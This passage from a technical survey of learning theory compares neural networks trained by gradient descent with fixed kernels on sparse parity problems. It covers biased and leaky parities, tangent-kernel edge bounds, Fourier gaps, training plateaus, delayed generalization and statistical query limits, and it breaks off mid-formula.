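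Later work supports much of the reply. Shi and colleagues prove a similar separation for inputs made of patterns, such as the lines and rectangles in an image. The label can be any function of how many relevant patterns are present, including their parity, as long as the two labels are equally common and every relevant pattern has the same positive correlation with the label. The irrelevant patterns must be independent of everything else. This family of problems is much broader, but it still requires each relevant pattern to give a clue on its own. They also prove that if the inputs are uniform instead, no polynomial-time statistical query learner, which receives only approximate averages over the data, can do even slightly better than guessing.

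Medvedev and colleagues show that if the training distribution may depend on the target, the frequencies of particular strings can encode a complete description of it. A specially built network can then decode this description while ignoring the labels, which they call a form of cheating. S can also be found from correlations among the unlabelled bits in Daniely and Malach's distribution, but their network is an ordinary one and finds S through the labels.

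The training distribution need not depend on S if it can differ from the test distribution. Medvedev and colleagues consider a mixture in which half the training strings are uniform and half have each bit equal to +1 with probability 1 − 1/n. Each relevant bit is then more correlated with the label than each irrelevant one, by an amount of order 1/n. A simple algorithm can detect this difference from about n² log n examples and recover a parity of any size. For a related mixture, they prove that a two-layer network can do the same in polynomial time, with a first step adjusted to k but not to S.

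They also trained a standard network of 1,024 ReLU units on parities of 25 out of 50 bits. Half of the training strings were uniform, and in the other half each bit was +1 with probability 0.98. The network learned to classify uniform test strings, whereas networks trained only on uniform strings or only on biased ones did not. Adding biased strings to the training data would not help a linear predictor over a fixed embedding, because the norm bound for uniform test strings holds however the weights were chosen.

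These results all depend on a favourable choice of training inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proves the first separation in which the network succeeds on every input distribution, though for a different class of functions. The input bits are divided into m known blocks of m² bits each, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies a hidden condition that certain of its bits have particular values. A two-layer ReLU network learns these functions in time exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A fixed embedding needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c, to get every sign right, however large its weights.

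## Whether a fixed kernel must already do slightly better than guessing

In Daniely and Malach's problem, a predictor that outputs a single relevant bit gets three-quarters of the labels right. So gradient descent might only amplify a signal that a linear method can also detect. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach and colleagues ask whether this is always the case. They use half the squared loss, so always outputting 0 has a loss of 1/2, and a predictor's edge is how far its loss falls below that.

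None of the earlier comparisons surveyed brings the kernel's edge over guessing below 0.1. In one, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, the network amplifies that edge fairly explicitly. The target has several outputs, each equal to one relevant bit plus a small multiple of the parity of all the relevant bits. A kernel can learn the bits, and the network then uses them to learn the parity.

### Biased sparse parities

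Malach and colleagues change the input distribution to make the kernel's advantage over guessing much smaller. They draw a fraction 1 − α of the strings uniformly. In the rest, the bits are still independent, but each is +1 with probability 3/4 and so has mean 1/2. The label is χ_S(x) in both cases.

Relevant and irrelevant bits have the same distribution, so unlabelled strings contain no information about S, unlike in Daniely and Malach's problem.

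Each bit is weakly correlated with the label, and the correlation is four times larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, whose average is 1/2^(k−1) on the biased strings. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits, whose average is 1/2^(k+1). On the uniform strings both averages are 0. Over all inputs, the correlation with the label is therefore α/2^(k−1) for a relevant bit and α/2^(k+1) for an irrelevant one.

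### One gradient step

The model has one trainable weight θ_i for each bit, and all the weights start at 0. Near the start, its output is approximately 2⟨θ, x⟩. Once some weights reach 3/n while the others stay between −2/n and 2/n, its output is the product of the bits whose weights reached 3/n.

A fixed subnetwork computes this product. For each bit, it computes a number s_i, which equals x_i if the bit's weight is large and 0 if it is small. It then multiplies the factors 1 + s_i − s_i². A factor equals x_i when s_i = x_i and 1 when s_i = 0, so bits with small weights do not affect the product. The subnetwork multiplies the factors in pairs, which takes about log n layers.

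At θ = 0 the output is 0, and its derivative with respect to θ_j is 2x_j. The gradient of the loss is therefore minus twice the correlation between x_j and the label:

- −4α/2^k for a relevant bit;
- −α/2^k for an irrelevant bit.

A step of size 2^k/(αn) raises the relevant weights to 4/n and the irrelevant ones to 1/n. For n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.2, the gradients are −0.1 and −0.025, the step size is 0.4, and the new weights are 0.04 and 0.01. Only the relevant weights exceed the threshold of 3/n = 0.03, so the model outputs exactly χ_S(x) and its loss is 0.

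The step also works with estimated gradients. An error of up to α/2^k in each entry moves a weight by at most 1/n, so the relevant weights end up between 3/n and 5/n and the others between 0 and 2/n. Each entry of the first gradient is an average of numbers of size 2, so on the order of 4^k·log n/α² examples are enough. This is polynomial in n if k is O(log n) and α is at least inverse polynomial in n.

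The model is already built to compute a parity, so training only has to find which bits the parity depends on. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture is very specific and that a single large gradient step is an odd way to train.

### The edge of any fixed kernel

On the uniform strings, the projection bound for squared loss limits a kernel with p features to an average edge of p/(2·C(n,k)) over the choices of S. On the biased strings, the loss cannot fall below 0. So for at least one S,

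edge ≤ α/2 + p/(2·C(n,k)),

however large the weights are. For kernels with infinitely many features, Malach and colleagues replace the last term with one that depends on the weight norm. The direct bound from Bessel's inequality gives a smaller term, B·R/√C(n,k).

If k = log₂ n and α shrinks like 1/n², gradient descent still reaches zero loss with polynomial resources. The edge of a kernel with polynomially many features is then at most about 1/(2n²) for some S. A kernel therefore does not need a constant edge for gradient descent to succeed.

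The term α/2 comes from assuming that the kernel is perfect on the biased strings, which is generous. With n = 128, k = 7 and α = 0.2, it allows an edge of 0.1, but the best weighted sum of the bits has an edge of only about 0.000026. The uniform strings are there mainly to shorten the proof, and Malach and colleagues also sketch a proof that the kernel's edge vanishes when all the strings are biased. Each bit is then 1/2 plus a deviation that averages 0. Multiplying out the parity gives products of these deviations, and most of the parity's squared size comes from products of about 3k/4 of them. Features built from a few bits capture little of this, and there are too many larger products for a fixed embedding to cover.

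### The experiment with an ordinary network

Malach and colleagues also trained a standard ReLU network with 128 hidden units on this distribution, with n = 128 and k = 7. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, set α to 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and ran each setting 20 times. They report that the network learned the parity when α was positive. The network has 16,640 parameters, and there are about 94.5 billion possible parities. A kernel with 16,640 features therefore has a loss, to within a millionth, of at least 0.475 for some S when α = 0.05, and at least 0.4 when α = 0.20.

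The result shows that biased inputs help an ordinary network, but it doesn't show that the network finds the relevant bits the way the specialized model does. Even at α = 0.20, a relevant bit's correlation with the label is only 0.003, and detecting it in a single step would take a batch of roughly 100,000 examples or more. The network may have accumulated this signal over many steps. It may also have used products of several relevant bits, which correlate more strongly with the label. For example, the product of six of the seven has a correlation of 0.1.

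### Why the tangent kernel must have some edge

In the biased-parity problem, the tangent kernel does slightly better than guessing. Malach and colleagues prove that it must do better than guessing if the network's output starts at 0 on every input.

Their theorem concerns approximate gradient descent, in which each step can use any vector within distance τ of the true gradient. Let C be a bound on the size of the network's output and its gradient, such that C² is at least the sum of their squared lengths for every input and every setting of the parameters. If training is guaranteed to end with a loss below 1/2 whichever approximate gradients it uses, then

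edge of the tangent kernel at the start ≥ τ²/(2C²).

If the true gradient at the first step of training were shorter than τ, the zero vector would be an acceptable estimate of it. Training could then use that estimate at every step and never change the parameters, which contradicts the guarantee. The gradient at the first step must therefore have length at least τ.

The network's linear approximation has the same gradient as the network at the start of training. Moving its weights a distance t against that gradient lowers the loss by at least tτ − t²C²/2, where the second term accounts for the curvature of the squared loss. Choosing t = τ/C² gives the theorem. The proof needs no assumptions about the target or the input distribution, and a similar bound holds for any smooth loss.

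A batch of m examples estimates the gradient to within about C/√m, so the theorem guarantees the kernel an edge over guessing of order 1/m. If training needs a million examples per step, the guaranteed edge is only about one in a million.

Malach and colleagues say that their example leaves a quadratic gap, because they compare the theorem with the upper bound α/2. A direct calculation for n = k = 2 closes this gap. In that case, the tangent kernel of their model is the ordinary linear kernel, and its exact edge is α²/(4 + α). Gradient descent succeeds with τ = α/4, so the edge is at most 4τ². The theorem's dependence on τ is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor.

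The theorem applies only if training succeeds with every estimate within the tolerance, even the least helpful, so it does not cover methods that exploit the exact details of individual examples. It extends to networks whose starting outputs are close to 0, provided that these outputs add less to the loss than the advantage over guessing that the theorem guarantees.

### Starting from a nonzero output

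If the network's output does not start at 0, the network can succeed even when the kernel does no better than guessing. Malach and colleagues show this with a problem they call leaky parities, in which S can be any set of at least two bits. A fraction 1 − α of the inputs are drawn uniformly and labeled with their parity over S. The remaining inputs are all the same string, with + at the positions in S and − everywhere else, and their labels are random.

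The inputs alone are enough to find S, because the repeated string makes each bit average α if it is relevant and −α if it is not. But no bit is correlated with the label, because the repeated string's labels are random and single bits are uncorrelated with the parity on the uniform strings.

The model resembles the earlier one, except that its output starts at −1 for every input. Near the start, its derivative with respect to θ_j is 2(x_j + 5α/3). The gradient of the loss is the average of (−1 − y) times this derivative. The part containing the label y averages 0, which leaves

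−2·(average of x_j + 5α/3).

This is −16α/3 for a relevant bit and −4α/3 for an irrelevant one. With a step size of 3/(4αn), the weights again become 4/n and 1/n, and the model outputs χ_S(x). The loss is then α, all of it from the random labels. The printed claim gives a step size of 1, but its proof uses 3/(4αn).

This example relies on the starting output being too low on average, so the gradient pushes it up on most inputs. How far each weight moves depends on the average of its bit, so the step finds S from the inputs alone. Any labels with the same lack of correlation would produce the same step. The specially built network of Medvedev and colleagues also ignores the labels.

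A kernel chosen before anyone sees the inputs cannot use this information. The model's tangent kernel at initialization has an edge of exactly 0. For any kernel with p features, there is some S for which the edge is at most p/(2·(2^n − n − 1)), which is exponentially small unless p is exponentially large. Memorizing the labels of p strings would give an edge of about the same size.

The two results together also show that setting a network's starting output to 0, as proofs often do for convenience, can make a problem unlearnable. If a network of polynomial size could learn leaky parities from an output of 0 with polynomially accurate gradients, its tangent kernel would have at least a polynomially small edge over guessing for every S, but the bound on kernels rules this out.

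In this example, a share α of the labels is random, so the loss cannot fall much below α/2. Reaching a smaller loss requires a different problem with a smaller α, whereas the loss reaches 0 in the biased-parity problem.

### If the designer of the kernel knows the inputs

Kernels fail on leaky parities only because the designer must choose the kernel without knowing the input distribution. For squared loss, Malach and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the distribution can always find kernels that do at least slightly better than guessing, whatever the network's initial output.

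The designer runs gradient descent from the network's real starting point with every label replaced by 0. This run depends only on the inputs. After T steps, it has passed through T + 1 parameter settings, each with its own tangent kernel.

With the true labels, the gradient has an extra term equal to minus the correlation between the label and the output's derivatives. If this term is shorter than τ at every step, the run with zero labels is also a valid run of approximate gradient descent on the real problem. Its final network then has the edge γ that training guarantees, and so does the tangent kernel at that network, because the network's output is one of the kernel's features. If the extra term reaches length τ at some step, the tangent kernel at that step has an edge of at least τ²/(2C²), as in the earlier proof.

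So at least one of the T + 1 kernels has an edge of min(γ, τ²/(2C²)), and a kernel chosen uniformly at random from them has an expected edge of at least 1/(T + 1) times that amount. The printed theorem omits the division by T + 1 in the τ term, although the proof requires it.

### When the first gradients are enough

The theorem about zero output gives a necessary condition for success, which is that the first gradient must be long enough to detect. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, give a sufficient one. For a hidden unit with weights w and threshold b, they consider the vector

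G(w, b) = E[y·x·1(⟨w, x⟩ > b)],

which is the average of label times input over the inputs that activate the unit. When the network's output is 0, the unit's first gradient is proportional to G. A direction is a gradient feature if, with probability at least p over the random starting weights, G points close to that direction and has at least a certain length.

In their main theorem, Shi, Wei and Liang prove that a sufficiently wide network, trained on enough examples, does nearly as well as the best network of a given size whose hidden weights all point along gradient features. With the other quantities fixed, the required width is proportional to 1/p and to the inverse square of the minimum length. For parities, the sum of the relevant bits is a suitable direction, because a network can compute the parity from that sum. The main step in proving that a network learns is then to check that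 the input distribution makes this direction a gradient feature. They use the framework to cover more general input distributions for parities than earlier proofs did, and also apply it to mixtures of Gaussians.

Sometimes the first gradient points in roughly the right direction but is too noisy to use. Shi and colleagues (2022), who study inputs made of patterns, find that a second step can fix this. The first step gives large weights to the relevant patterns and leaves a small error on each irrelevant one. If an input contains many irrelevant patterns, these errors can add up to more than the signal. But the irrelevant weights are now much smaller than at the start, so they have less influence on whether a unit is active, and the second gradient has smaller errors.

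The experiments used parities of 5 out of 100 patterns. A classifier trained on the hidden units after one step was about 52% accurate, and one trained after two steps was about 100% accurate. The tangent kernel and random features did much worse than the fully trained network. When the patterns were uniform, all three methods performed about as well as guessing.

Their lower bound for fixed embeddings is weaker than the one for biased parities. For some target, the hinge loss is at least p₀ times Daniely and Malach's bound for uniform inputs, where p₀ is the probability that an irrelevant pattern is present. Since the theorem assumes p₀ ≤ 1/2, it never rules out a loss of 1/2, which is far better than guessing. When irrelevant patterns are rare, the bound is close to 0, and one gradient step may be enough for the network.

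### Many noisy copies of a few hidden bits

Real inputs such as images and gene measurements often contain many correlated numbers that reflect a few underlying causes. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models this with N independent, uniform hidden bits. The d observed numbers form N clusters, and each number is its cluster's hidden bit multiplied by independent noise whose mean is usually nonzero. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity.

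A cluster's signal is the sum of the squares of its noise means. Every cluster must have at least a fixed share of the total signal, and the total must grow in proportion to d. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden layer and then updates only the output layer. For fixed N and accuracy, the number of examples needed grows only like log² d, but the running time grows roughly in proportion to d because each unit has d weights.

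When the label is the parity of two or more hidden bits, no single observed number is correlated with it, so the network lacks the linear signal that biased parities provide. It can still learn because random starting weights already respond strongly to the hidden bits. The copies in a cluster share the same hidden bit, so each cluster's contribution to a unit's input does not shrink as d grows. For each unit, the problem therefore effectively has N bits, and because N is fixed, the unit's first gradient does not shrink either.

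A fixed kernel can use the same redundancy. Suppose d bits form three equal clusters, and each bit is a copy of its cluster's hidden bit with a 10% chance of being flipped. The average of a cluster, divided by 0.8, is close to the hidden bit, so the product of the three rescaled averages is nearly the parity. This product is a weighted sum of products of three observed bits, so it is a linear predictor over a fixed embedding. Its B·R is about 10 for every d, so the number of examples in the usual norm-based guarantee does not grow with d either. The theorem of Cornacchia and Massoulié therefore explains how a shallow network can learn from redundant inputs, but it does not show an advantage over fixed kernels.

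## How gradient descent finds the bits under uniform inputs

With uniform inputs, neither a single bit nor a product of fewer than k bits correlates with the label. A hidden unit's gradient can still differ between relevant and irrelevant bits, because it averages the label only over the inputs that activate the unit. Barak and colleagues explained how this difference arises, proved that a small network can learn from it, and trained many kinds of network on the problem.

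### The signal in the first gradient

Consider a ReLU unit with weight 1 on every bit and no bias, and let n be odd. The unit is active when more than half of the bits are +1. If the network's output is 0, the first gradient step changes the unit's weight on bit j in proportion to

E[y·x_j·a(x)],

where a(x) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Without the factor a(x), this average would be 0 for every bit.

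As in the biased-parity problem, y·x_j is a product of k − 1 bits if bit j is relevant and k + 1 bits if it is not. The activity a(x) equals 1/2 + Maj(x)/2, where Maj is the majority vote of the n bits. The average of y·x_j·a(x) is therefore half of a Fourier coefficient of majority. The coefficient's order, the number of bits multiplied together, is k − 1 for a relevant bit and k + 1 for an irrelevant one.

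For n = 5 and S = {1, 2}, the unit is active on 16 of the 32 strings. On these, x_2 is +1 11 times and −1 5 times, so it sums to 6, and the average for bit 1 is 6/32 = 0.1875. For bit 3, the product x_1·x_2·x_3 is +1 on 7 active strings and −1 on 9, so the average is −2/32 = −0.0625. The table compares this case with k = 4.

| Parity size | Average for a relevant bit | Average for an irrelevant bit |
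|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| k = 4 | −0.0625 | 0.1875 |

For k = 2, the step moves the relevant weights three times as far as the irrelevant ones. For k = 4, the weight on the one irrelevant bit moves furthest. Barak and colleagues define a function as having a Fourier gap of γ at S if its coefficients on S with one bit removed are larger in size, by at least γ, than its coefficients on S with one bit added. The activity a(x) has a gap of 0.125 for k = 2 and no gap for k = 4.

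The failure at k = 4 happens because the string is so short. In general, the average for a relevant bit is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the average for an irrelevant one, so it is larger whenever n > 2k − 1. With nine bits and k = 4, the relevant averages are again larger, by a factor of 5/3.

The gap shrinks quickly as k grows, because one bit has an influence of order 1/√n on the vote, and a product of k − 1 bits has an influence of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Barak and colleagues prove that majority has a gap of at least 0.03·(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2) when n ≥ 4k. A batch of m examples estimates each average to within about 1/√m, so detecting the gap takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

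With n = 51 and k = 2, the averages are about 0.056 and 0.001 in size, and about 8,000 examples are enough to classify all the bits correctly with 99% probability. With k = 4, the averages are about 0.0011 and 0.00007, and reaching the same probability takes about 22 million examples. This increase in examples is close to the factor of 51² given by the formula.

For odd k, a unit without a bias gets no signal. Flipping every bit reverses the majority vote but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so majority's coefficients of even order are 0. A bias breaks this symmetry. With n = 7, k = 3 and a bias of −2, the unit is active when at most two bits are −1, and the averages are 0.039 for a relevant bit and −0.023 for an irrelevant one. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* proves that a tanh unit with equal weights and a suitable shift has a gap of order n^(−(k−1)/2)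 for every fixed k, odd or even.

### From the first step to a trained network

Theorem 4 of Barak and colleagues uses this signal to prove a guarantee for even k and odd n. A ReLU network with about k·2^k units, trained on the hinge loss, reaches an expected loss of at most ε at its best step, whichever k bits are relevant. The width also grows with the logarithm of k/ε but does not depend on n. For k = 4 and ε = 0.1, about 370 units are enough. Up to logarithmic factors, the string must have at least on the order of k⁴ bits, and the batch must contain about n^k examples.

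Every hidden weight starts at 1 or −1 at random, and every bias starts at a random value between −1 and 1. Each unit's weighted input is a sum of an odd number of 1s and −1s, which is always odd, so a bias this small never changes whether the unit is active. Each unit has a copy with the opposite output weight, so the network's output starts at 0.

As in Daniely and Malach's proof, the first step includes a penalty that exactly cancels the starting weights. In each unit, the new weights on the relevant bits all have size 1/(2k), and they either all keep their starting signs or all reverse them. The weights on the irrelevant bits are smaller by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1), so the step nearly erases them.

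If a unit's k relevant weights start with the same sign, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1), then after the step either the unit or its copy computes approximately (s/(2k) + b)₊, where s is the sum of the relevant bits and b is the bias. The biases don't change because their gradient is a coefficient of even order k. With about k·2^k units, the network very likely contains a suitable unit for each bias that the zigzag construction needs. Training then adjusts only the output weights, which is a convex problem.

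The condition on n keeps the irrelevant bits from overwhelming the relevant ones. Each irrelevant bit has a weight of roughly 1/(2n), so together they typically change a unit's input by about 1/(2√n). The proof allows an error of 1/(8k²) per unit, so n must be at least about 16k⁴. With the paper's larger constants, k = 4 requires strings of more than ten million bits.

Sampling errors add up across the irrelevant bits in the same way. Each must be about √n times smaller than would be necessary just to identify S, so the batch grows from n^(k−1) to n^k examples. Only the first step needs a batch this large. The later steps, on the order of k³rn²/ε² of them for a network of width r, can use batches of any size. (The main text of the paper has r²n in place of rn², and the batch size in the full statement has too low a power of k, but its power of n is right.)

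The theorem does not cover odd k, other starting weights or small first batches, although training succeeds in experiments with each of these. It also assumes that the hidden layer is frozen after one step. Shi and colleagues rederive the result in their framework of gradient features and add a version that trains both layers, but they still require even k and starting weights of 1 and −1.

### Other starting weights

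With arbitrary starting weights, a unit's activity is a weighted majority vote. If no small group of weights dominates, the vote's coefficient on a set T is approximately proportional to the product of w_i/‖w‖ over the bits in T. When all weights are equal, each factor is 1/√n, which again gives the scaling n^(−(k−1)/2). In general, the first step moves each relevant weight in proportion to the product of the other relevant weights.

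To test whether the gap persists, Barak and colleagues averaged over all 2^15 strings of 15 bits. For weights drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, the gap was often comparable to that of majority. Their test was weaker than the definition, because it required only that the largest gradient on any relevant bit exceed the largest on any irrelevant bit. Units with a sine activation also had gaps, which were somewhat smaller than majority's at the start and grew during training in ten runs.

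A proof for random weights needs a lower bound on the coefficients of order k − 1, and few such bounds are known. The approximation above treats the weighted sum as Gaussian, and the standard Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the resulting error by a term of order 1/√n. For k = 4 the signal is only of order n^(−3/2), so this bound cannot establish that the signal exists.

### Why the loss stays flat for most of training

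Training curves for sparse parities usually show a long plateau, during which the network does no better than guessing, followed by a sudden drop in the error. Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified model called the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the string into k blocks of n′ = n/k bits, computes one weighted sum per block, and multiplies the k sums to give the output f(x). They assume each block contains exactly one relevant bit and use the loss −y·f(x).

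In this model, the population gradient is exactly 0 for every irrelevant weight. For the relevant weight v_i in block i, only the terms with the relevant bits of the other blocks survive the average, so under training with very small steps

rate of growth of v_i = product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

This is the same multiplicative growth as in a ReLU unit, but without the approximation. If k = 3 and the relevant weights all start at 1, they stay equal, and their shared value v grows at a rate of v². So v = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and diverges as t approaches 1.

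The error depends on whether v outweighs the irrelevant bits in its block. Suppose each block has 10,001 bits and all the weights start at 1 or −1. The weighted sum of the 10,000 irrelevant bits is then typically about 100 in absolute value, and their weights never change. The error is still 49% when v reaches about 35, at t = 0.97, and it falls to 1% when v reaches about 271, at t = 0.996. The relevant weights grow throughout, but their growth has almost no effect on the error for the first 97% of the time.

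Theorem 6 of Barak and colleagues proves that, for every k ≥ 3, if the product of the starting relevant weights is positive, the share of training time that remains once the error reaches 49% is at most of order n′^(1−k/2), up to logarithmic factors. The plateau therefore takes up a larger share of training as the blocks get longer.

Another theorem covers training on batches of any size, even one example at a time. With a suitable schedule of learning rates, and again if the starting product is positive, the model reaches an error of ε in about n′^(2k−1)·log(1/ε) steps, up to logarithmic factors. With one example per batch, the number of examples equals the number of steps, so its exponent is 2k−1. This is more than twice the exponent for finding the bits from a single large batch, which takes about n^(k−1) examples. Both theorems benefit from an architecture in which irrelevant weights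 receive no signal on average, so they do not carry over directly to ReLU networks.

### Training ordinary networks

The experiments of Barak and colleagues, published in 2022, covered 15 architectures:

- networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or z^k activations;
- single units with four activations that can represent a parity on their own, each with and without a trainable output weight;
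- a PolyNet in which each of the k sums reads the whole string.

They trained each architecture on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with k = 2, 3 and 4. Batch sizes were the powers of 2 from 1 to 1,024, and every batch contained new examples. They also varied the starting distribution (uniform, Gaussian or random signs) and the loss (hinge, squared or cross-entropy). A run succeeded if it classified all 8,192 test strings correctly within 100,000 steps. A configuration counted as successful if at least one of four learning rates produced 5 or more successful runs out of 25.

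Every combination met this criterion, which is lenient because it allows 80% of the runs to fail at the best learning rate. When the batches were large enough, however, nearly all runs succeeded. A small transformer, a type of network common in language models, also learned these parities, but it needed batches of at least 16 and the Adam optimizer.

Success on problems this small does not show how the networks learn. For n = 30 and k = 4 there are only 27,405 possible sets of four bits, so a program that checked one set per step would also finish within 100,000 steps. Barak and colleagues therefore looked for signs that gradient descent was searching at random, and several observations suggested that it was not.

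None of a million runs finished much earlier than usual, whereas a random search is as likely to succeed at the first step as at any later one. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar times, so the starting weights mattered more than the random choice of examples. The number of steps also increased with k, although nothing in the networks favoured functions of few bits.

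On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k. The exponent also rose at larger n, so the scaling measured on small problems cannot be extrapolated. Random search over sets of k bits would not show this rise. Barak and colleagues suspect that it happens because the weights drift during training, so successive steps no longer estimate the same gradient.

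Experiments with label noise ruled out another explanation, that the networks carry out Gaussian elimination. Flipping each label with probability p multiplies every average in the gradient by 1 − 2p, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. ReLU networks of width 100 learned parities of 3 out of 50 bits even when 49% of the labels were wrong. Gaussian elimination fails completely with that much noise, whereas averaging still works but needs about 2,500 times as many examples because the signal is 50 times weaker.

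### Progress that the loss does not show

If training works by accumulating a weak signal, some quantity should change steadily during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any hidden weight since the start of training. Random errors in the gradient typically move a weight a distance proportional to √t after t steps, but a consistent signal moves it a distance proportional to t. The largest change should therefore grow faster when the labels are parities than when they are random, and it did, even while the loss was flat. Plots of individual weights show that the loss began to fall once the relevant weights had overtaken all the others.

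This measurement rules out a search with no memory of its earlier steps, but it does not prove that the Fourier gap is the cause. A program that tries every set in a fixed order also makes steady progress that does not show in its error. Barak and colleagues point this out and rely on the gradient calculations to explain the mechanism.

The plateau did not appear in wide networks with the activation z^k, where the error started to fall immediately and fell faster with larger widths and batches.

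Another experiment used networks with several hidden layers and the activation z². When one such layer is trained on its own, its gradient is exactly 0 for k greater than 2, because the derivative of z² is linear in the input bits. When the layers train together, the derivatives of the later layers supply the missing factors of the input bits. Networks with two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second learned parities of up to 4 out of 30 bits in all ten runs within 20,000 steps.

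### Wider networks

Barak and colleagues tested widths from 1 to 3 million on parities of 3 out of 30, 40 and 50 bits, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The number of steps levelled off at large widths, whereas a network of r units that searched independently would find the answer about r times as fast as one unit. Extra width helped mainly by making very slow runs rarer.

Width appears to matter more on a harder problem. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) reports that wider ReLU networks learned parities of 6 out of 100 bits sooner than narrow ones. Its largest network had 50,000 units and trained on one example at a time for 20 million steps. Identifying the six bits from the first gradient of a single unit with equal weights would take more than a billion examples. The network needed far fewer, so it must have benefited from its many units, the steps after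 the first, or both. The one-step analysis therefore explains where the signal comes from but does not predict how long a wide network takes to learn.

### Delayed generalization on small samples

Training usually reuses a fixed set of examples, which a network can fit without finding S. Barak and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 100 on samples of various sizes. With a large sample, training and test error fell together, and with a very small one the network never generalized. With sample sizes in between, the training error reached 0 long before the test error fell, a pattern known as grokking.

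A penalty on the size of the weights let the networks generalize from smaller samples, but too large a penalty prevented them from learning. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) finds the same delay on parities of 2 out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50 bits, and proposes changing the hidden layer's gradients to shorten the delay.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for the late improvement. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, they studied networks of 512 ReLU units trained on a fixed sample with a weight penalty and added noise. In their theory, the trained network is uncorrelated with the parity until the sample reaches a critical size, and then the correlation rises abruptly. In the experiments, the rise occurred somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples.

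A version of the theory that treats the units as independent draws from one distribution roughly predicts when learning starts, but greatly underestimates how much the error falls afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between units. Units that start out slightly better aligned with the target receive larger updates. As they reduce the remaining error, the other units receive a weaker signal and the penalty shrinks their weights. When the theory also allows the typical weight size to differ from bit to bit, its predictions closely match the measured error. However, it describes only the state that training eventually reaches, so it doesn't predict how long training takes.

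### Later proofs for ordinary training

Researchers have since removed some of the restrictions in Theorem 4. For k = 2, *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that a ReLU network learns with a standard training method. Each unit's weight vector starts in a random direction, both layers train together on the logistic loss, and every step uses a new batch. The batch size and the total number of examples can each be as small as n times a power of log n, and the width can be as small as a power of log n.

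The weighted-vote approximation shows why k = 2 is easier. The gradient for the unit's weight on bit 1 is proportional to its weight on bit 2, and vice versa. If the unit's output weight is positive, the sum of the two weights grows exponentially and their difference shrinks; if the output weight is negative, the difference grows instead. Even a signal of size 1/√n therefore comes to dominate in time proportional to log n.

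While the network's output is small, the units barely influence one another, and Glasgow shows that many of them pick up the signal in this way. Their output weights then grow too, which makes their hidden weights grow faster, so a small fraction of successful units is enough. If the output weights were fixed and equal in size, the other components of the hidden weights might grow almost as fast as the signal.

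*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for general k by changing both the activation and the training rule. Each unit computes ⟨w, x⟩^k, with weights that start at ±1 and a fixed output weight of ±1. The derivative of z^k has degree k − 1, so the population gradient is exactly 0 on irrelevant bits. On a relevant bit, it is k! times the product of the other relevant weights, up to sign, as in the PolyNet. This holds for both odd and even k.

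Each step uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries smaller than 0.1·k!, while a penalty shrinks all the weights. In half of the units, the output weight equals the product of the signs of the relevant weights, and the gradient then exactly offsets the penalty on those weights. All the other weights in the network shrink towards 0.

After on the order of k·log n steps, what remains is a collection of units with every pattern of signs on the relevant bits. Their outputs add up to a multiple of the parity. For k = 2, one unit of each kind gives

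2(x_1 + x_2)² − 2(x_1 − x_2)² = 8·x_1·x_2.

The required width is exponential in k but grows at most logarithmically with n. The batch must contain about n^(k−1) examples, because the gradient from a single example is typically about n^((k−1)/2) in size, while the signal does not grow with n. Training takes so few steps that the total number of examples is also about n^(k−1). Kou and colleagues list n^(k+1) examples for the theorem of Barak and colleagues, but that figure assumes that every step uses the large batch.

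With these changes, the activation has to match k, and taking signs works only if the relevant directions line up with the individual input bits. Glasgow's training method, by contrast, works equally well after any rotation of the inputs. Kou and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that extending the proof to ReLU units is difficult.

Neither proof covers small batches. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training on one new example at a time takes about n^(k−1) steps for a k-parity with k ≥ 2. They proved a version for Gaussian inputs, using a modified update and training the layers separately. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) points out that their proof does not cover strings of signs. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes the corresponding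 lower bound as a conjecture proved only under specific assumptions.

For uniform strings and k ≥ 3, ordinary ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights learned from small batches in the 2022 experiments, but there appears to be no published proof that they do.

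## What learning under uniform inputs costs

Barak and colleagues proved that gradient descent can find the k relevant bits among n uniform bits from about n^k examples, and Kou and colleagues lowered the exponent to k − 1. Going much lower is hard because a gradient is an average over examples and, by Bessel's inequality, one average can be sensitive to only a few of the possible parities.

### What one average can reveal

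Michael Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model describes learners that have access to data only through averages. The learner chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within τ of its true average over labelled examples. Any number within that tolerance is a valid answer, including the one least useful to the learner.

Since the label y is 1 or −1, every query has the form a(x) + y·b(x), where b(x) is half the difference between Φ(x, 1) and Φ(x, −1). For the target χ_S, its average is

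E[a] + b̂(S),

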